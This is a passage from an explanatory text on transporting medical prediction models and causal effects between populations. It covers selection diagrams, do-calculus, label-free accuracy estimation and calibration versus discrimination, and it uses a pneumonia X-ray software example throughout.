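Positivity concerns patients' characteristics, which both samples record, so the company can look for kinds of clinic patient that its hospital data lack. *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) describes positivity as testable in principle but hard to test when there are many characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics produce more than a million combinations, so almost any sample will lack most of them.

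Conditional transportability is an assumption about outcomes in the target population, so nobody can test it without outcome data from that population. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh describe it as uncertain and sometimes controversial in practice. They recommend a sensitivity analysis, which recalculates the result under stated violations of the assumption.

Meeting one of these conditions can make the other harder to meet. Adding characteristics to X makes conditional transportability more plausible, because fewer relevant differences remain unmeasured, but it also makes gaps in the source data more likely. The pneumonia company could remove its positivity problem by leaving age out of X. The calculation would then run without any warning and give 77% for everyone at the clinics, including children. That figure would rest on the assumption that the software detects pneumonia in children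 as well as it does in adults of the same severity. A regulator should therefore ask for the list of characteristics and the reason for each omission, as well as the result. How the company can assess the software in children is a separate problem, because reweighting adult data cannot supply data on children.

Several sources of labelled data can help with both conditions. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues point out that the sources only have to cover the target population jointly, so a study of people under 60 and another of people over 60 can together support a claim about both age groups. The company could also project its sensitivity at the clinics separately from two hospital groups. If the projections differed by more than chance would explain, at least one would be wrong, though the data would not show which. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because the clinics might differ from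 both hospital groups in the same way.

### Accuracy without labels

Some methods aim to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without any labels, often without stating an assumption about what has changed. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such method can work in general. Perfect knowledge of the source population and of every input the model would receive in the target is not enough to calculate an arbitrary model's accuracy there. The calculation also requires an assumption that pins down how outcomes relate to inputs in the target. Any method that gets the right answer relies on such an assumption, even if it is unstated.

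In an invented example, a hospital tests software on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a disease. The software flags 180 of those 200 and 80 of the 800 healthy patients, so it classifies 90% of patients correctly. At a new site, it flags 500 of 1,000 patients, but nobody has checked which patients have the disease.

One reading is that flagged patients are as likely to be ill at the new site as in the hospital (69%), and unflagged patients as likely to be healthy (97%). The software is then right about 83% of the time, and 36% of the new site's patients have the disease. The other reading is that the software flags the same share of ill patients and the same share of healthy patients at both sites, and the new site has more ill people. Then the software is right 90% of the time, and half the new site's patients must have the disease, because 90% of 500 ill patients plus 10% of 500 healthy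 ones makes 500 flags.

The first reading is covariate shift, and the second is what computer scientists call label shift. Both fit all the observed data, and Garg and colleagues use the same contrast to show that a method that works for one must fail for the other. If the site knew from outside information roughly how common the disease was, it could tell 36% from 50% and so decide between the two readings. Steingrimsson, Wen and colleagues use the overall rate of disease in a similar way to relax the assumption of conditional transportability.

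Garg and colleagues also offer a practical method that uses the model's confidence in each prediction. If a model is wrong on 10% of the source data, the method finds the confidence level below which 10% of its source predictions fall. If 25% of its predictions on the new data fall below that level, the estimated error rate is 25%. On a range of image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same confidence level separates right from wrong predictions in the new population. Garg and colleagues found that this held very well in their benchmarks, but they acknowledge that the method must fail for some kinds of shift. To rely on it, a regulator would have to know that the new population differs from the old one in the way the benchmarks' new data differed from their source data.

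In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the assumption is wrong. Their model predicted which customers of a music-streaming service would cancel. They changed the data in known ways, then estimated the model's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, without using the labels. In one scenario, customers actually used the service less. In another, customers behaved as before, but a simulated database fault recorded zero activity for half of them. The third combined both changes.

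They compared reweighting with optimal transport, which matches new records to old ones and carries over the old labels. Reweighting is right if the customers have changed, and optimal transport is right if only the way their data is recorded has changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What had changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
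|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Reweighting was almost exact when behaviour had changed, but worse than no correction when the recording was at fault. Optimal transport had the opposite pattern, and both methods were worse than no correction when behaviour and recording had both changed. Leest and colleagues generally got better estimates by handling the two changes separately, but they needed records from the data pipeline showing which parts of it had failed.

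X-ray departments can face the same ambiguity. If the clinics' images are hazier than the hospitals', the patients may have different lungs or the clinics may have older machines. Reweighting the hospital cases towards hazy images is reasonable if the lungs differ but misleading if the machines do, because a poor machine can make clear lungs look hazy, so its hazy images come from different patients than a good machine's. The company can choose between these explanations only if it knows how the images were produced, and a selection diagram is a way to record that knowledge.

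## How does a causal diagram show which differences matter?

The images alone can't show whether the clinics' X-rays are hazy because the patients' lungs are different or because the machines are older. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, argue that this is the usual situation. Data can show that two populations differ, but the right adjustment depends on what causes the difference. An analyst therefore has to state some causal knowledge before calculating anything, and Pearl and Bareinboim propose doing so in a diagram.

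### Arrows and paths

A causal diagram consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from smoking to gum disease means that smoking directly influences gum disease. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that determines its value from the variables with arrows into it and from background factors outside the diagram. Drawing the diagram requires knowing which variables enter each rule, but not the rule itself. A missing arrow is a definite claim that one variable does not directly influence another. If no arrow runs from yellow fingertips to gum disease, bleaching people's fingers would not change their gums. A dashed arc joins two variables that share an unmeasured cause.

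A path is any chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Yellow fingertips predict gum disease because of the path "yellow fingertips ← smoking → gum disease". Among people with the same smoking history, the fingertips don't help predict the disease, so knowing the smoking history blocks the path. Knowing the middle variable also blocks a path like "severity → image → flag", where the arrows all point the same way. Once you know the image, severity doesn't help predict the software's flag, because the software uses only the image.

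A collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it, does the opposite. Two coin tosses are unrelated, but if a witness tells you that at least one came up tails, and you then see that the first came up heads, you know that the second came up tails. The path "first coin → witness's report ← second coin" is blocked until you learn the report or something the report influences.

In a causal diagram, two variables are independent given a set of others if that set blocks every path between them, a condition called d-separation. Conditional transportability is an independence of this kind, so if the diagram includes the population as a variable, an analyst can check for it by tracing paths.

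The last piece of notation, do(x), distinguishes imposing a treatment from observing who takes it. P(y | x) is the share of people who recover among those who take a drug, and P(y | do(x)) is the share who would recover if everybody took it. P(y | x) can be much lower if mostly very ill people take the drug. In the diagram, do(x) deletes every arrow into x, just as a randomised trial removes the influence of patients' own reasons for taking the drug.

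### Marking where populations differ

A selection diagram is a causal diagram of both populations with extra square nodes labelled S. An S node points to each variable whose mechanism or background factors may differ between source and target. Changing the value of S represents moving from one population to the other.

The pneumonia company's calculation of 77% for adults at the clinics corresponds to a diagram with a single selection node, "S → severity → image → flag". Knowing severity blocks the only path from S to the flag, so the software's results at each severity carry over. By leaving out a second selection node that points to the image, the company has assumed, perhaps without considering X-ray machines at all, that machines, technicians and everything else that affects an image, apart from severity, are alike in the two places.

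Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, describe a selection diagram as representing assumptions about what stays the same between populations. A diagram with no S nodes represents the strongest possible assumption, that the populations share every mechanism. If every variable has an S node, no mechanism is assumed to be shared, and nothing learned in the source population can help in the target.

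### Age, language skill and a biomarker

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with three imaginary cases in which researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York. The figures below are invented.

Suppose 80% of younger patients and 40% of older ones recover if they take a drug. Half the patients in Los Angeles are older, so the trial finds a recovery rate of 60%. In New York, three-quarters are older. If age is the only difference, the diagram has one selection node, "S → age → recovery". Write z for age and mark New York's quantities with a star. The New York rate is the average over age groups:

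P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P*(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | do(x))

A drug can't change anybody's age, so the last term is just P*(z), New York's age mix. Age also blocks the path from S to recovery, so the rate at each age is the same in both cities, and the star on the first term can go:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

This gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. It is the reweighting that the company used for severity.

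In the second case, the researchers have no record of age, only a measure of language proficiency. Older people tend to be more proficient, but proficiency has no influence on the treatment or the recovery. In Los Angeles, 20% of the younger patients and 80% of the older ones are proficient, which makes half of all patients. In New York, 65% of patients are proficient. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by proficiency, as with age, would give 56%.

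That figure is wrong whichever way the difference arose. New Yorkers may be the same age as Angelenos but acquire the skill earlier. The selection node then points to language skill, which affects nothing else in the diagram, so the trial's 60% still applies. Or New York may have more older people. Then the node points to age, and the true rate is 50%.

| Why more New Yorkers are proficient | True recovery rate in New York | Los Angeles rate, unadjusted | Los Angeles rate, reweighted by proficiency |
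|---|---|---|---|
| They acquire the skill earlier | 60% | 60% | 56% |
| More of them are older | 50% | 60% | 56% |

Reweighting changes the estimate when it should stay the same, and changes it by less than five points when it should change by ten. This happens because a proficient New Yorker and a proficient Angeleno are likely to differ in age, and age is what affects recovery. A health system that recorded only proficiency couldn't tell which row applied to it.

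In the third case z is something the treatment changes, such as whether a patient's blood pressure comes under control. Suppose that in the trial 90% of treated patients whose pressure came under control avoided a stroke, against 60% of the other treated patients. The drug controlled blood pressure in 70% of Angelenos, so 81% avoided a stroke. New Yorkers respond less well, which puts the selection node on blood pressure. The averaging starts as before, but z now depends on the drug, so P*(z | do(x)) no longer reduces to P*(z). If no hidden factor influences both who takes the drug and whose pressure comes under control, P*(z | do(x)) equals P*(z | x), the share under control among New Yorkers who already take it:

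P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z | x)

If that share is 40%, then 72% would avoid a stroke. An analyst who used the share of all New York patients with controlled blood pressure, perhaps 20% because most of them don't take the drug, would get 66%. To use the correct formula, the researchers need only an observational study in New York. If a hidden factor does influence both, they need a second randomised trial there, but it only has to measure blood pressure, so they can avoid the long wait for strokes to occur.

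### When are the measured variables enough?

Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, after deleting the arrows into the treatment, the set and the treatment together block every path from the selection nodes to the outcome. If the researchers have measured such a set, and the treatment doesn't affect any variable in it, the age formula gives the right answer. In the first case the set is age. In the second, where New Yorkers merely learn earlier, the set is empty because no path leads from S to recovery. If the treatment affects any of the variables, the researchers must also be able to work out how it affects them in the target, as with blood pressure.

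Measuring more variables doesn't always help. *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2016) gives a diagram in which S points to a variable that influences the outcome, and a hidden factor influences both that variable and the outcome. The variable might be body weight, which differs between two countries because of diet, and the hidden factor might be a gene that increases weight and affects recovery. If researchers ignore weight, the path from S through weight to recovery stays open. If they compare people of equal weight, they open the path S → weight ← gene → recovery, in which weight is a collider, because a heavy person in a country with little food is more likely to carry the gene than an equally heavy person where food is plentiful. Either way, recovery still depends on the country, and a larger sample wouldn't change that.

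Analysts can handle more complicated diagrams with the do-calculus, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. Stated loosely, the first rule lets an analyst drop an observation that other variables have made irrelevant. The second allows swapping "made to take the drug" for "seen to take the drug" when no hidden or unblocked common cause interferes, and the third allows dropping an action that doesn't affect the quantity in question. The blood pressure derivation uses the second rule on its last term and the first rule to remove the star.

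Researchers have proved that an effect carries over to the target population if the rules of do-calculus can turn it into an expression in which no term contains both a do and an S. Terms with a do and no S come from the source experiment, and terms with an S and no do come from observing the target population. A term with both would require an experiment in the target population, which transport is meant to avoid.

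The resulting formula also shows what to measure. In a larger example from Pearl and Bareinboim, with two selection nodes, two of the variables in the diagram never need to be measured, and only two quantities must come from the target population.

### When no formula exists

The theorem doesn't specify which rules to apply or in what order, so failing to find a derivation might only mean that the analyst gave up too soon. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2013 paper solves this problem with an algorithm. It breaks the effect into factors and tries to take each one directly from the source or, failing that, to compute it from observations of the target. If neither works for a factor, the algorithm stops. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that the algorithm is complete, meaning that whenever it stops without a formula, no formula exists.

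The proof shows that two worlds could then produce exactly the same data but differ in the effect. The smallest example has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden factor that influences both, and an S node on the outcome. Suppose half of all people carry an unmeasured trait, and only those people choose to take a drug. In the source population, people recover if they have either the drug or the trait but not both. When people there choose for themselves whether to take the drug, no one recovers. In a trial there, half of those given the drug recover, and so do half of those not given it.

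The target population differs from the source in how recovery works, in one of two possible ways. In world A, people recover if they have both the drug and the trait or neither. In world B, everyone recovers. When people in the target choose for themselves, carriers of the trait take the drug and the others don't, so everyone recovers in both worlds. Neither trials in the source nor observation of the target can therefore distinguish A from B. But if a health ministry gave everyone the drug, only the carriers, who are half the population, would recover in world A, while everyone would recover in world B.

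Completeness is relative to the diagram, which assumes nothing about the form of the mechanisms. Pearl and Bareinboim call their results a worst-case analysis and note that extra assumptions, for instance that some causes don't interact, can permit more transfers. In his 2019 blog post *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, Pearl answers criticism on this point from Anders Huitfeldt and co-authors, who doubted that selection diagrams help when effects vary between people.

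An invented example shows what they disagreed about. A drug gives a rash to 10% of the people who would otherwise not have one, and prevents none. In the source country, 2% of people have rashes without the drug, so 11.8% have them with it. In the target country, where the drug isn't yet on sale, 20% have rashes because of a local plant. Since the causes of rashes differ, an ordinary selection diagram has an S node on the rash, and the algorithm finds no formula. But if we know that the drug acts in the same way in both countries, we can work out that 28% of people in the target country would have rashes with it (20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%). Cinelli and Pearl, in a paper with the same title as the post, refine the diagrams to show separate mechanisms behind one outcome, only some of which may differ. This largely answers the objection, but the analyst has to know more than the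 original diagrams required.

### Prediction without intervention

For a diagnostic model, we want to know how outcomes relate to the model's inputs in the new population. This relationship is P*(y | x), which contains no do-operator. *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) addresses this problem, using the example of a website that wants to predict from an advertisement's format whether a customer will buy. Age influences both which format a customer sees and whether the customer buys, and the company is about to expand to another country.

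If the new country differs only in age, census data on age are enough. With w for age, x for the format and y for a purchase, the formula is:

P*(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, w) × P(x | w) × P*(w) ÷ Σ P(x | w) × P*(w)

The extra factor P(x | w) is needed because the people who see a given format are not representative of the country. If the new country differs only in how the site chooses formats, the company needs the new selection rule for each age. If buying behaviour differs, the source data don't help, and the company has to collect purchase data in the new country.

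An example with invented figures shows how this differs from a question about effects. Half the site's customers are over 40, and 80% of the younger customers and 20% of the older ones see a video. Among those who see it, 10% of the younger and 30% of the older buy. In one new country, three-quarters of customers are over 40. In another, the age mix is the same as at home, but the site shows the video to 40% of the younger customers and 60% of the older ones.

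| | Home country | Older customers | New rule for showing the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who buy, among those who see the video | 14% | 19% | 22% |
| Share who would buy if everybody saw the video | 20% | 25% | 20% |

Changing the rule leaves the effect of the video at 20% but raises the prediction from 14% to 22%. The diagram shows why, because the path "S → format ← age → purchase" has a collider at the format. An intervention deletes the arrows into the format, so the selection node S no longer matters. A prediction conditions on the format, which opens the path. The same could happen to a medical model that uses whether a doctor ordered a certain blood test as an input. If doctors in the new country order the test for different patients, the model's predictions can go wrong even though the disease is the same.

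Correa and Bareinboim give a complete algorithm for this problem too, and it allows some arrows to differ between the two populations. One of their examples shows that an analyst may have to measure a variable in the target population that is neither the outcome nor a predictor.

For the pneumonia software, the company can add the machines to its diagram as "severity → image ← machine", with the image leading to the flag and selection nodes on both severity and machine. Blocking every path from S now requires both severity and machine, so the company should also split its hospital cases by machine. Suppose it finds that the software catches 95% of severe cases on any machine, but 70% of mild cases on new machines and 50% on old ones. A quarter of the hospitals' mild cases came from old machines, which gives the 65% found in the original test. If half of the clinics' mild cases come from old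 machines, the software will catch 60% of them, and its sensitivity for adults at the clinics will be 74% rather than 77%, which puts it below the regulator's threshold.

The company can rule out a selection node on the flag with near certainty. If the clinics run the same version of the software with the same cut-off, the place can affect the flag only through the image. The company can't as easily rule out another node on the image, because the clinics' patients may also differ in build or in other lung diseases. A diagram also doesn't show whether positivity holds, so adding age to it would not make up for the lack of children in the hospital data.

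### Combining several sources

The 74% figure combines the software's results from the hospital test, severity data from a disease registry, and perhaps machine data from an equipment survey. None of the three could have produced it alone. Bareinboim and Pearl's 2016 paper calls the general problem data fusion. It describes each dataset by the population it came from, whether the researchers intervened or only observed, and how people got into the sample, to decide which parts of the answer each dataset can supply. The paper reports that several datasets together can be enough even when no smaller group of them is, and that when its algorithm fails, larger samples won't help.

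*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) contrasts this with conventional meta-analysis, which takes a weighted average of studies and so is "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". Pearl works through eight imaginary studies of one treatment, each with its own selection diagram. Some can supply the target effect directly or after a calculation. Others come from populations too different to supply it, and averaging them in would bias the result, but they can still be useful. For example, one has a different mix of patients from the target but the same relation between patient type, treatment and outcome, so it can make the estimate of that relation more precise.

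*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) has a smaller example with two sources. The first supplies only observations, and it differs from the target in a single variable, so its other mechanisms carry over. The second supplies experiments that nobody can repeat in the target. Neither source resembles the whole target system, but each provides one factor of the formula for the target effect. Multiplying the factors and summing over the intermediate variables gives that effect.

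All this assumes that the sources describe people with the same variables, and real records often don't. A hospital may grade pneumonia on a five-point scale while a clinic writes only "mild" or "severe". Causal abstraction, which studies maps between causal models that describe one system at different levels of detail, may help here. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) applies it to transport and gives a range of possible answers where the older theory gives a yes or no. But the paper covers only a source and target that share their variables and their diagram, so it doesn't solve the problem of mismatched records.

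Two other papers deal with part of it. *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment* (2026) combines a small trial with a large observational study when each records some characteristics that the other lacks. It aims to improve the estimate for the trial's own population, not for a new one. *Augmented transfer regression learning for completely missing covariates* (2026) handles characteristics that are wholly missing in the target. It assumes that, among people with the same outcome and the same recorded characteristics, the missing characteristics have the same distribution in both populations. According to the paper, this assumption is most plausible when the characteristics are missing because of the study's design rather than the kind of people in it, and it can fail when two studies define a variable differently or record it in different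 detail.

If the clinics had no record of severity, the company would have to assume that pneumonia patients of the same age are equally ill in clinics and hospitals. That is very unlikely, given how family doctors refer patients.

### Nobody knows the true diagram

All of this starts from a diagram, and nobody can be sure the diagram is right. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram, since the analyst must judge how two populations differ as well as how one of them works. But they argue that anyone who carries a result from one population to another makes such judgements anyway. They complain that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because citing a threat looks prudent while stating an assumption invites criticism.

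The pneumonia calculation supports them. The company that reported 77% had assumed that the machines didn't matter, and its arithmetic would not have revealed this. A reviewer who knows X-ray departments could have seen in the company's diagram that no selection node pointed to the image, and asked why. A diagram can also show the company what to find out next, in this case which machines the clinics own, and finding that out costs far less than a new clinical study.

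The reply gives no reason to believe the assumptions. Some diagrams imply independences that the data can contradict, and Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms that infer diagrams from data might help where knowledge is lacking. But in the language example, two diagrams fit everything the researchers had recorded, and the true recovery rates differed by ten points. Choosing between the diagrams requires knowing how New Yorkers learn languages or recording their ages. A company seeking approval also has a reason to leave out selection nodes, and a reviewer without the relevant expertise may not notice.

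The more elaborate formulas have rarely been used. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (2016) describes selection diagrams as the only published formal framework of their kind for deciding which variables to adjust for. But it reports no known published case with a convincing argument that an effect could be transported only by adjusting for variables that the treatment had changed, as in the blood pressure example. The strongest practical reason to use the diagrams is that they help with the simpler task of choosing what to measure and adjust for.

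The definition calls for a selection node wherever a mechanism *might* differ, and almost any mechanism might differ between a hospital and a clinic. A cautious analyst would therefore put nodes on nearly every variable, and the algorithm would then rule out most transfers. An analyst who leaves out trivial differences is judging their size, which the diagram cannot show because it marks trivial and enormous differences with the same kind of node.

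## Which measures of performance survive a change of population?

The 74% estimate for the clinics required the software's results broken down by severity and by machine. A regulator often sees only summary figures from the source population, such as an AUC and a calibration plot, and has to judge which of them will hold in another population. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, argues that this depends on whether the model's inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs.

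### Predicting from causes and from effects

A prognostic model forecasts something that has not happened yet, often from its causes. Age and diabetes help cause heart attacks, so a model that uses them to estimate ten-year risk predicts in the causal direction. A diagnostic model usually predicts in the anti-causal direction, from effects to their cause. For example, a stroke changes a brain scan, and the model infers the stroke from the scan.

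Van Amsterdam defines a change of case-mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the mechanism that turns causes into effects stays the same. A selection diagram shows this as a single selection node, S, pointing at the cause. The diagram is "S → predictors → outcome" for prognosis and "S → disease → findings" for diagnosis.

A change of case-mix should alter a prognostic model's discrimination but not its calibration. Calibration depends on the distribution of outcomes among people with given predictors, which stays the same under the prognostic diagram. For a diagnostic model, calibration should change but discrimination should not, because discrimination depends on the distribution of predictors among people with a given outcome, which stays the same under the diagnostic diagram.

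Two invented models illustrate the pattern. The prognostic model correctly assigns a 5% risk to people under 60 and a 20% risk to older people, and it flags the older people. They make up a fifth of patients in a general practice and four-fifths in a specialist clinic. The diagnostic model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The disease it detects affects a fifth of the people in a screening programme and half of those in a hospital.

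| | Prognostic, general practice | Prognostic, clinic | Diagnostic, screening | Diagnostic, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate among flagged people | 20% | 20% | 69% | 90% |
| Outcome rate among unflagged people | 5% | 5% | 3% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 83% | 23% | 90% | 90% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The prognostic model's probabilities are right in both places, but its AUC falls in the clinic because most people there are over 60, so age separates them less well. The diagnostic model separates patients equally well in both places, but if it gives flagged hospital patients a 69% chance of disease, that estimate is 21 points too low.

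If something that causes both the predictor and the outcome is more common in one population than in another, neither positive predictive value nor sensitivity carries over. Suppose 80% of smokers and 10% of other people have yellow fingertips, and 10% of smokers and 1% of others develop lung cancer, whatever the color of their fingertips. Where a fifth of people smoke, 7% of those with yellow fingertips develop the cancer, and 60% of those who develop it have yellow fingertips. Where three-fifths smoke, the figures are 9% and 76%.

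### Why each half holds

Write f(x) for the probability that a prognostic model gives to a person with characteristics x. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated in the source, so that f(x) equals the true risk at every x found there. In the diagram, knowing x blocks the path from S to the outcome, so the true risk at x is the same in the target:

P(Y = 1 | x, target) = P(Y = 1 | x, source) = f(x)

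The model's error is therefore zero at every x, so its average error over any mix of people is also zero. This conclusion also depends on positivity (overlap), because f(x) may be wrong at any x that never occurs in the source. For example, if the source contains only adults, a model can be perfectly calibrated on it and still be badly wrong for children.

"Perfectly calibrated" is a stricter condition here than in most validation reports. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for everyone, but the true risk is 5% for men and 15% for women. In a population with equal numbers of each, 10% have the outcome and the calibration plot looks perfect. In a population that is three-quarters women, 12.5% have the outcome, but the model still predicts 10%. Every real model has errors of this kind, so calibration is likely to drift somewhat even when the diagram is right.

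The proof for diagnosis needs less. Sensitivity at a cut-off t is P(f(X) > t | Y = 1). Conditioning on disease status blocks the path from S to the findings, so people with the disease have the same distribution of findings in both populations. The score depends only on the findings, so the same share of cases exceeds t. The same reasoning for people without the disease shows that specificity is unchanged. The AUC is also unchanged because it compares the scores of a random case and a random non-case. These results hold even if the model is badly calibrated or otherwise poor, as long as both populations contain cases and non-cases.

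### Simulated and real models

Van Amsterdam simulated both kinds of model in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. In the diagnostic version, 20%, 33% and 50% of people in these settings had the disease. A single test result averaged 0 in healthy people and 1 in ill people, with the same spread in both groups, which gives an AUC of 0.76 in every setting. But a patient with a result of 0.5 has a 20% chance of disease in the screening programme and a 50% chance in the hospital.

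In the prognostic version, people's risks averaged 9% in screening and 33% in both general practice and the hospital, but they varied less in the hospital than in general practice. A perfectly calibrated model would have an AUC of 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital. General practice and the hospital have the same outcome rate but different AUCs, so a regulator can't predict a prognostic model's AUC from the outcome rate alone.

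Van Amsterdam trained each kind of model in each of the three settings and tested it in all three. Between settings, the prognostic models changed in AUC and the diagnostic models changed in calibration. These changes were inevitable because the simulated patients followed the diagrams.

For evidence about real patients, van Amsterdam reused a published review of cardiovascular prediction models, which supplied 1,170 validation studies of 342 models with an AUC from both the original study and the later one. Van Amsterdam measured each change in AUC as a share of the original AUC's distance above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as 20%. The variance of these changes was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

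The difference is in the predicted direction, but only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and those covered 11 models. The comparison is also not adjusted for study size, and small studies give more variable AUCs. Van Amsterdam accepts that "diagnostic" and "prognostic" are crude proxies for the direction of the arrows, since many diagnostic models include causes such as age. The review had no numerical data on calibration, so this test covers only discrimination.

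Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, measured calibration in patients at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. Their results at first seem to count against the theory. The more two hospitals' patients differed, the worse a prognostic model from one was calibrated at the other. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, was 0.61 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy.

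Bertsimas and colleagues' measure of difference combined predictors and outcomes, so it also captured differences in how similar patients fared at different hospitals. Van Amsterdam's definition of case-mix excludes such differences, which Bertsimas and colleagues suggest could come from unrecorded tumour genetics or different standards of care. Their results therefore don't contradict the theorem, but they suggest that its conditions often fail in practice. A regulator shouldn't assume that a model will stay calibrated abroad just because it is prognostic.

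### The spectrum effect

The sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic models also fail to hold across populations, because they vary with how common the disease is. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review in which about a third of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests showed a significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage point increase in prevalence.

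This variation is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that it arises because most diseases are matters of degree. Diabetes, for example, is defined as a blood glucose level above a threshold, and a slightly inaccurate test mostly misclassifies people close to that threshold. In a population with little diabetes, most people who have it are only just above the threshold, so the test misses a larger share of them. Few healthy people are just below it, so false alarms are rarer.

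In their simulations, the same test could perform very differently at the same prevalence. With a fifth of people ill, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95% when glucose-like values had a distribution with a single peak. When the ill and the healthy formed two well-separated peaks, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 99%. Researchers create this kind of separation when they compare obvious hospital cases with healthy volunteers.

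One of their hypothetical examples is a test for bacterial infection. A study of 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic found that sensitivity and specificity were both 97%. A study in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a family doctor's patients with respiratory symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection using the first study's figures and a 50% chance using the second's. The doctor uses the correct prevalence in both calculations, so adjusting for prevalence doesn't fix the error.

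The diagnostic diagram "S → pneumonia → image" is wrong for the pneumonia software because it represents pneumonia only as present or absent. Severity varies among people with pneumonia, and it differs between hospitals and clinics. The theorem can hold only if severity replaces the yes-or-no diagnosis in the diagram.

Patients without the disease also differ between populations. Hospital patients without pneumonia may have heart failure or another lung disease that looks like pneumonia on an X-ray, so specificity may well be lower in a hospital than in a clinic. To project specificity for the clinics, the company would need to know what conditions their patients without pneumonia have.

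### Markers that are one cause among several

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, doubt that either set of measures often carries over. They assume that a disease occurs when a complete set of causes comes together. Their example is APOE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Some carriers never develop the disease, so it must also require other causes, which the paper calls universal causes. Some people without the variant do develop it, so alternative causes must be able to replace the variant. In their model, people develop the disease if they have the universal causes and either the variant or the alternative causes.

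In the source population, 25% of people carry the variant, 30% have the universal causes, 15% have the alternatives, and 11% develop the disease. In the target population, those figures are 30%, 40%, 20% and 18%. An analyst who knows only how common the disease is in the target has to decide what to assume is the same in both populations.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Risk with the variant | Risk without it |
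|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 69% | 80% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Target, true values | 68% | 78% | 40% | 8.0% |
| Target, if risks carry over | 74% | 76% | 30% | 4.5% |
| Target, if sensitivity and specificity carry over | 69% | 80% | 43% | 7.6% |
| Target, if all causes shift equally | 70% | 76% | 38% | 7.7% |

The risk among carriers is the share of people with the universal causes, so it changes when that share does. Both risks carry over only if the populations differ in nothing but how common the variant is, which is the assumption in van Amsterdam's prognostic diagram. Sadatsafavi and colleagues find this assumption implausible even for a score like QRISK3, which predicts cardiovascular disease from up to 22 characteristics of British patients. A doctor who uses it unchanged in another country has to assume that all the causes it leaves out, such as pollution and poor preventive care, are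 equally common there.

A common correction is to multiply every predicted odds by the ratio of the disease odds in the two populations. In this example, the corrected predictions are much closer to the true risks than the uncorrected ones. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show that this correction is equivalent to assuming that sensitivity and specificity carry over. They propose a third approach, which multiplies the odds of all three causes by the same factor, here 1.44, so that the disease becomes as common as in the target population.

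One paper compared the approaches on 10,000 simulated pairs of populations for each of several patterns of difference, and none was best for every pattern. Keeping the risks fixed gave exact results when the populations differed only in how common the marker was. The paper's own method did best when all the causes of the disease became more or less common together. To choose an approach, an analyst therefore still has to know something about why the disease is more common in one population than in the other.

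For a diagnostic test the roles reverse, and the "universal causes" are whatever a case needs to show up on the test. For the pneumonia software, that might be an X-ray clear enough to show the shadow. The alternative causes would be other conditions that produce a similar shadow. Sensitivity and specificity carry over if clear X-rays and these other conditions are each as common in one place as in the other.

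### When nothing changes between test sites

Under Van Amsterdam's framework, either calibration or discrimination should change when case-mix differs between hospitals. If both stay the same, the hospitals most likely had similar patients. This is a reason for caution when developers present steady results across several hospitals as evidence that a model will work anywhere, as they often do. For a diagnostic model, stable discrimination with shifting calibration is better evidence, because it shows that the model was tested on a different population and performed as expected.

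Bertsimas and colleagues similarly point out that researchers often validate a prognostic model at only one or two outside hospitals, where good calibration may simply mean that the patients resembled those in the development data.

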